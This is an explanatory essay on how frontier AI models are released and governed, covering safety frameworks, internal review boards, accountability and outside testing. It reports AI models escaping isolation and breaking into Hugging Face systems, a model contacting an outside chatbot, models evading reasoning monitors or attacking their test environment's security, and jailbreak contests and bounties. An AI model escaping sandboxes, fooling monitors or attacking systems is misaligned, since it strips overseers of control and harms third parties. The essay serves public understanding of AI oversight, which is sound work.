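# Wide participation in foreseeing AI risks, and narrow accountability for releasing frontier models

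## How a frontier model comes to be released, and who can take part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Within legal limits, each developer decides whether to offer a new model, to whom, and on what conditions. A few executives usually make this release decision, but many more people could notice a danger beforehand, including engineers elsewhere in the company, outside specialists in biology or computer security, and members of the public who will live with the results. Can a developer ask many people what might go wrong with a model and still leave the decision to a few who are accountable for it?

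### Safety frameworks

Most large developers work from a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards those capabilities require, and who makes the decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on the use of a model and some form of accountability. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

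Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company replaced that version of its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justifies this change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Meanwhile, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks.

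### The steps of a release

Risk managers in older industries divide their work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies the same division to frontier AI. A model's release roughly follows these stages, with publication and monitoring at the end. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because the company published parts of its reasoning during the process.

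Developers start by listing threat models, which are specific ways a model could lead to serious damage. By METR's count, the most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For Astra, the pressing threat was cyberattacks. A criminal could use the model to break into well-defended systems, or the model could break into them without being asked. Lists like these have gaps, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

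The next step is to test whether the model could do what the list describes. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks built from known flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 recent ones, and during that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

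The developer then adds safeguards and tests those too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did this. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built tests that deliberately gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also stop some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

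Some risk always remains. About one in twelve of those disguised requests still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other layers of protection to stop them. Someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a number alone rarely settles the question. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model fell short of the threshold for help with novel weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, and released the model.

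Very few people decide whether to release a frontier model. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision.

The developer then reports publicly on the model, usually in a system card, a long document covering its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and published its system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the same day. The summary reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. Readers had known since August that Astra might be dangerous in cybersecurity, but they got the detailed evidence only when the model was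 released, too late for their objections to affect whether it came out that day.

After release, the developer watches for misuse and for failures of its own safeguards, and updates the list of harms with what it learns. If a model does badly in a test before release, the developer trains it further and repeats the earlier steps.

### Internal, limited and public release

A developer can deploy a model internally, give access to selected customers or partners in a limited release, or release it publicly so that anyone can sign up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

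Anthropic's Mythos models went through all of these. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. By then Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own coding and data generation. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable, whose safeguards pass queries on certain topics to a weaker model. Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The people who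 decide on a release can therefore also choose who gets access and with which safeguards.

Developers use a model internally before releasing it, partly for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and that OpenAI bases its decision on public release partly on what it sees of the model in its employees' daily work. Developers also have a commercial reason to use a model internally first. Stix and colleagues point out that a strong model can automate the work of an AI company's researchers, its scarcest labour, which helps the leading company pull further ahead. They expect some developers to keep their best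 systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal use "appears absent". Developers have since filled part of the gap. OpenAI put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use, and Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already publicly analysed.

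At the internal stage, an OpenAI model can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and problems can start even earlier. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so an adviser consulted only before public launches would have had no reason to review it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. On that view, scrutiny should begin before the model is finished.

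### Foresight and decision

Risk foresight means listing what could go wrong and judging how likely and how serious it is. Deciding whether to go ahead despite those risks is a separate task. Ziosi and colleagues also distinguish the two, treating risk identification and risk analysis as their own stages and placing both risk acceptance and deployment decisions under evaluation.

The basic case for asking many people about risks but having only a few decide on release is that the two jobs plausibly benefit from different numbers of people. Each extra person looking for dangers can add one to the list, and if it turns out to be nothing, only the time spent checking it is lost. Adding people to the release decision does not obviously improve it, and when forty people share the decision, perhaps none of them will feel obliged to explain it afterwards.

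Foreseeing risks and deciding on release are harder to separate at the planning stage, before any testing, when a developer decides how much risk is acceptable and whom to involve. Whoever sets a risk threshold makes part of the release decision months in advance, and people who only help search for risks afterwards work within limits that someone else chose.

### Degrees of participation

"Taking part" can mean four quite different things. Anthropic's policy has an example, or something near one, of each.

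1. Being informed: the participant learns what the developer found or decided. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports, which set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead, with at least 200 employees. The public gets a redacted version.
2. Being consulted: the developer asks for an opinion before it decides, and may ignore it. Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and seek criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders. That feedback goes with the report to the two people who decide.
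3. Having to be answered in writing: the developer may still disagree, but it must put its reasons on record. The nearest thing in the policy concerns employees who report a possible breach of it. The company must investigate and document both the report and its findings, though the policy does not itself promise the employee a copy.
4. Holding a veto: the release cannot go ahead without the participant's consent. If Anthropic's case for proceeding rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must both approve the risk report.

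The second and third degrees differ more than they appear to, because a decision-maker can ignore a consultation without anyone noticing, whereas a written answer takes effort and leaves a record that others can check later. The fourth also changes the participant's position, because anyone who can stop a release shares responsibility for the releases they allow.

### What accountability means

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

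Anthropic's policy clearly answers the first two questions. The chief executive and the designated officer approve a report that must explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks, and they send it with their decision to the board and the trust. The third question is harder because the policy's governance section attaches no penalty to a decision that turns out badly. Any consequence has to come from elsewhere, such as the board's ordinary power over management or a court. A system card alone falls short for a similar reason. It contains a great deal of explanation, but most of its readers have no way to demand a better one.

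### Two failures and four channels

When a release does harm, the process may have failed because nobody saw the risk, or because somebody saw it and nothing changed.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring seems to have failed more at noticing problems than at acting on them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It then widened the coverage. A smaller incident on September 20 shows that a problem can be noticed quickly but stopped slowly. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two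 and a half hours.

Involving more people, with more varied expertise and better access, helps to find risks that nobody has seen. It does little when an executive has already received a warning and disregarded it. The remedy then is a duty to reply, a power to halt the release, or protection for the person who keeps raising the warning. In a third case, the decision-makers weigh the risk and accept it for stated reasons, as OpenAI did with Astra's ability to evade monitors. Accepting the risk may prove a mistake, but it differs from disregarding the warning, and outsiders can hardly tell the two apart without a written record.

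Developers and their critics have proposed four main ways to involve more people. One is an internal review board, a standing group of senior staff or directors that examines the evidence once testing is under way and either advises on the release or decides it.

Outside experts take part mainly in testing. Some are red teamers, who try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the fault. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 red teamers from 29 countries access to successive versions of GPT-4o before launching it in 2024. A newer arrangement is meant to give outsiders access close to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards on site.

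Public deliberation brings in people with no special expertise. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the population. The participants then study balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups before being surveyed again. Such deliberation fits best at the planning stage, when a developer is deciding which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable.

The last channel lets employees raise concerns at every step, including after release. In March, Anthropic (2026) published an updated policy that gives employees more channels for reporting concerns and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and if colleagues disagree about publishing it, the internal safety group decides.

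## The case for an accountable executive advised by an internal board

Most frontier developers already work roughly this way, with an internal review board advising the one or two executives who decide. Somebody has to accept the residual risk, and defenders of this arrangement think a named person who has seen all the evidence will do that more responsibly than a group, even if executives are no wiser than other people.

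### One owner, quick decisions and full access

Suppose a committee of twelve votes seven to five to release a model, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The five can say they voted against the release, and each of the seven can point to the other six or to the experts who briefed them. If a chief executive made the decision, the directors know whom to question and, if the answers are poor, whom to dismiss. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* adopted in April 2025, likewise makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for "accepting any residual risks" and for the final decision to deploy. Letting the chief executive designate someone else weakens accountability slightly, since outsiders may never learn who decided.

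A single accountable executive also has to weigh all the consequences of a release. A safety team that answers only for accidents has reason to refuse too many releases, and a sales team has reason to approve too many. The chief executive answers for both accidents and sales, at least in principle.

One person can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had a few days of test results on Astra when it concluded, on the night of August 6, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It told the public the next day. OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and that summer it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When the new monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and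 research staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board can meet that fast, so someone must already have the authority to act.

This is a much better argument for the power to stop quickly than for the power to release quickly. Delaying a launch by a week mostly costs money, although it can also reduce safety if defenders are waiting to use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

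Executives, like other insiders, also have the advantage of seeing information that would be dangerous to publish. Judging whether a safeguard will hold, for example, may require knowing exactly how testers got around it, and those details would help attackers. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers for its risk reports, it gives them nearly everything too, but they receive a report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has already approved it.

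Access to the evidence does not guarantee good judgement, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the gap in monitoring before the breach to the company having underestimated what the model could do. The people with the best access to the evidence had misread it. An executive who decides alone therefore needs advisers whose job is to question the company's assumptions, and it matters a good deal who appoints them and what happens when they object.

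### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's internal review board is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any question the group cannot. Members see the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and any other relevant material, and may ask independent experts for an opinion. They can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

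These advisory groups cannot block anything. OpenAI says that its leadership may decide without its group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster", so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. OpenAI's separate council on well-being also only advises.

The board of directors and its Safety and Security Committee, higher up, hold the power to block a release. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The framework describes the committee's role more loosely. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Neither description requires the committee's consent before a launch, so a release goes ahead unless the directors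 intervene.

Chief executive Sam Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, so he was helping to oversee himself. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* names the legal entities responsible under Californian and European law, and still relies on the 2025 rules for deployment decisions. In August the company announced that it would revise those rules, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new safeguards for training.

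The staff who prepare the evidence have also moved. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. A company spokesperson denied this to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and listed research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now divide the work by subject. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together, though OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Either way, the Safety Advisory Group can only review what reaches it, so somebody needs to write up any danger that combines two subjects, such as a model that improves its own hacking skills.

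### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

The officer who decides alongside Anthropic's chief executive is called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took the post in October 2024. The job is unusually broad. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work gets enough resources, interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations.

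Giving one officer all these duties means that someone knows the policy well and cannot plead ignorance. It also means that the officer judges their own work. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff somewhere else to send complaints and requiring that any complaint about the officer reach a board member.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see a great deal, including the internal criticism of each risk report. They see it only after the two executives have approved the report, except in the special case where the board and the Trust both hold a veto. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than for each new model, so the directors may approve or question a general account of risk some time after a particular launch, though a significantly more capable public model requires its own published analysis.

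The trust, the more unusual of the two bodies, has members with no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed it to choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also had the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. Changes to the safety policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust. The trust therefore has power mostly over the people who supervise the chief executive, and little over any particular model. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

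### Google DeepMind's councils and the joint Microsoft board

Google DeepMind divides the work among several councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired in 2025, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of highly capable future systems and recommends precautions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company promised that when a model reached an early-warning threshold, "appropriate" governance bodies would review and approve a response plan. It gave these two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples.

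The power to approve the plan may not be stronger than OpenAI's advisory role, because the wording does not specify which council must agree or whether an executive could go ahead if one refused. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, still found it unclear in July 2026 which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

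Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to review new models for major risks before public release. In theory, such a board is harder for one chief executive to control than a board drawn from a single company, because the other company's members don't answer to that person. But both companies wanted to sell products built on the same models.

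### Designing a board

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the options for a company creating such a board. The company has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper does not recommend one design for every company.

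A board's legal form affects its independence and its access to information. A group inside the company can easily see confidential material, but its members' careers depend on the people they advise. A separate entity is more independent. Meta, for example, set up a trust and a company to run its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post. An outside body needs a contract to get information and to make its rulings binding, and a developer that dislikes the rulings might not renew the contract.

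The board's powers also have to match its resources. Part-time members who get the file two days before a launch can do little with a veto except use it blindly. If members work full-time and have good access but no veto, the launch may go ahead even after they find a flaw and report it clearly.

Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) applies a risk management model from banking and other industries to the whole company, not just the board. The first line is the people who create and manage the risk. At an AI developer, these are the researchers, the product teams and their managers. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who check and advise the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors so that management cannot suppress its findings. Schuett expects the model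 to reveal risks that nobody was monitoring because everyone assumed someone else was, though he acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well it works.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line fairly well. Anthropic's officer spans the first two, since the same person approves the risk and oversees the policy for controlling it. The closest thing Anthropic has to a third line is a regular internal review and a roughly annual check by an outside firm. Anthropic limits the outside check to whether the company followed its own procedures, so the firm could find full compliance without assessing whether the release was a good idea.

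### What has happened to such boards

The early record is poor. Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had held a meeting. Because the council never gave any advice, its failure is little evidence about whether advice works, but it shows how easily a dispute over members can end a board that management can dissolve at will.

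In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid the outcry. The board had seen the danger and warned the executive who could act on it, but he went ahead with the announcement. Whatever influence the members had in the end came from resigning publicly, not from their formal advice.

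The main problem with Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board was that people went around it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported the allegation in June 2024, in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, and Microsoft first denied it, then later confirmed it. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. On these accounts, a review board can lose control of a release without anybody formally overruling it, because the directors above it do not know which models it has reviewed.

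Documented cases of a board delaying a frontier release are hard to find. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's committee could ask for a delay, but would not discuss whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in mid-August 2026, and OpenAI explained why without identifying the person or body that had made the decision. The pause shows that the company can stop when it is worried, but the company has not disclosed whether its advisers had to persuade reluctant executives.

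In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed some of its own lapses: it had finished one round of tests three days late, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but the company had found its own breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule.

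### How outside graders score the arrangements

Two groups have graded developers' governance, using quite different methods, and Anthropic comes first in both.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

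Governance had the widest gap between typical practice and the best existing practice. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, Schuett's third line. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

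These numbers measure what companies have put in writing, so a company that never mentions its excellent risk officer would get no credit for having one. They reflect whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic was also scored before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Still, low scores are hardest to excuse in governance. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced AI, whereas companies in other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades.

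The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looks at practice as well as documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, including survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven experts then gave each company letter grades, which the institute averaged. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

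| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Three of the four indicators in the governance column concern whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic's B is not mainly a grade for its officer, board and trust. The institute grades risk governance separately, as one of four indicators under safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Its written recommendations address internal boards more directly. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear decision-making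 authority.

Removing OpenAI's override would achieve less than it appears to, because leadership chooses the group's members every year and the chair who settles its disagreements. If the group had a veto, a chief executive who wanted a different answer could wait for the next round of appointments. For a veto to have much effect, members would need secure terms or to be appointed by the board of directors.

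### Can an adviser depend on the company it judges?

The obvious objection is that internal advisers work for the company whose products they judge. Their pay, their promotion and often the value of their shares depend on it. They also share its outlook, which may be worse than being afraid to speak up, because it can keep them from noticing a problem at all.

Hospitals and universities have faced a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a research ethics committee must approve most federally funded studies on people before they begin. Most members usually work for the institution that wants to run the study and will receive the grant. Federal rules compensate by requiring at least one member who has no other tie to the institution. The rules also bar officials from approving a study that the committee rejected, though officials may stop one that it approved.

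Evidence on how well these committees work is mixed. Lee Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed a single low-risk study through the committees of 43 clinics for military veterans. One exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,700 hours of staff time over 19 months. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office sent a proposal for a fictitious surgical gel to three commercial committees, which charge for reviews. Two rejected it and the third approved it. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American committees and found that none had measured how well the committees protect research participants.

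So a veto and an outside member do not guarantee a sound or even a consistent judgement, and the process can be very slow. A developer with three rivals close behind would not accept a process that took anything close to 19 months. The fictitious gel also suggests that moving reviewers outside the institution does not make them independent, because a committee that depends on fees has a reason to please the customers who pay them.

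The best reply to the objection is that advisers who depend on the company can still be useful if someone independent of it sees their advice. Anthropic's procedure comes close, since internal criticism of a risk report goes to trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can see whether the two executives dismissed it. But the trustees would need the same papers before the decision to ask about an unanswered objection in time for the company to act on it. OpenAI could adopt the hospitals' one-way rule and let its chief executive overrule a favourable recommendation freely, but an unfavourable one only with the consent of the Safety and Security Committee. The chief executive would still be accountable for every release. Only disputed releases would take longer, and a few extra days seem most worthwhile for those.

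An internal board needs directors who can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

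## The case for testing by outside experts

Outside testers seldom depend on the developer for their pay, so they have less reason than internal advisers to play down a fault. They may also look for faults where the company's own engineers saw no need to.

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) examined the argument, using some unpublished material from the company, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An internal reviewer might have written the same thing, but customers and lawmakers would probably never have read it.

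Many specialists favour outside testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it. But fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry, and the survey assumed audits required by law and overseen by competent regulators. Most outside testing today is voluntary and much briefer than such audits.

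Outside testers advise the people who decide whether to release a model, but do not replace them. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the "safety of our models remains our responsibility".

### Red teams, contests and bounties

Recruited red teamers usually get the least access. They test an early version of a model through much the same interface a customer would use. OpenAI set up a standing Red Teaming Network in 2023, which specialists apply to join. OpenAI pays members for their work, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Members can publish their own research, but confidentiality agreements often cover their work on a particular model. Once they report a fault, the company decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter, or leave it unfixed and describe it in the system card.

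Contests bring in many more people for much less time. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, about 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make models from eight companies misbehave. According to a 2024 transparency report by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, participants held about 17,500 conversations with the models, and judges accepted roughly 15% as successful attacks. The companies had months to study the results before the public saw them. People with no special training could evidently find faults quickly, though some of the tasks, such as getting a model to do bad arithmetic, had little to do with catastrophic harm.

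Critics soon asked what this testing achieved. Michael Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, compared exercises across the industry and found little agreement about their purpose, their methods or what a company should do with the results. Their criticism still applies to any developer that reports only how many testers it hired. OpenAI had a hundred or so people in 29 countries test GPT-4o, but to judge how useful the testing was, a reader would also need to know how many faults they found, how serious those were and how many OpenAI fixed.

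A bounty pays for results instead of time. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard and none of them succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two versions differed, so the results do not prove that the larger crowd made the difference, but they do show that one version of a safeguard can withstand thousands of hours of attack while another fails within days.

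The developer also writes the bounty's rules, so a tester who discovers an unexpected kind of danger may earn nothing, even though that report could be the most valuable.

### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Most people who come across a fault in a model have no contract with its developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) pointed out that companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal dangers. A researcher who runs them may lose an account or face legal action. The paper proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts.

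Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), calling for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a way to pass reports between companies, since an attack on one model often works on others. Software companies have run comparable programmes for years. Such programmes cost little to run and bring in reports from people no recruiter would have thought to invite. Legal protection makes it safe to send a report, but the developer can still ignore it.

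### Evaluation before release

Some developers give a specialist organisation access to a model shortly before launch, as Anthropic recently did with Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) took no payment and had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed these terms, but the company under evaluation had still been free to edit the independent verdict that the public read.

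Outside evaluators can get serious faults fixed quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. It found two new security flaws and combined them with other weaknesses into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters.

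Outside testing becomes less informative as models improve. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR relied mainly on the company's information and used its own tests as a supplement. An evaluator in that position is largely checking the developer's account of the model, and needs to see the evidence behind it.

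Tests tied to a launch also miss models that a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to cover these models by assessing companies instead of single releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR then considered whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could start operating inside these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. To answer that properly, an evaluator needs to see how the monitoring works in practice.

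### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Its employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic applies to its own agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available for questions throughout.

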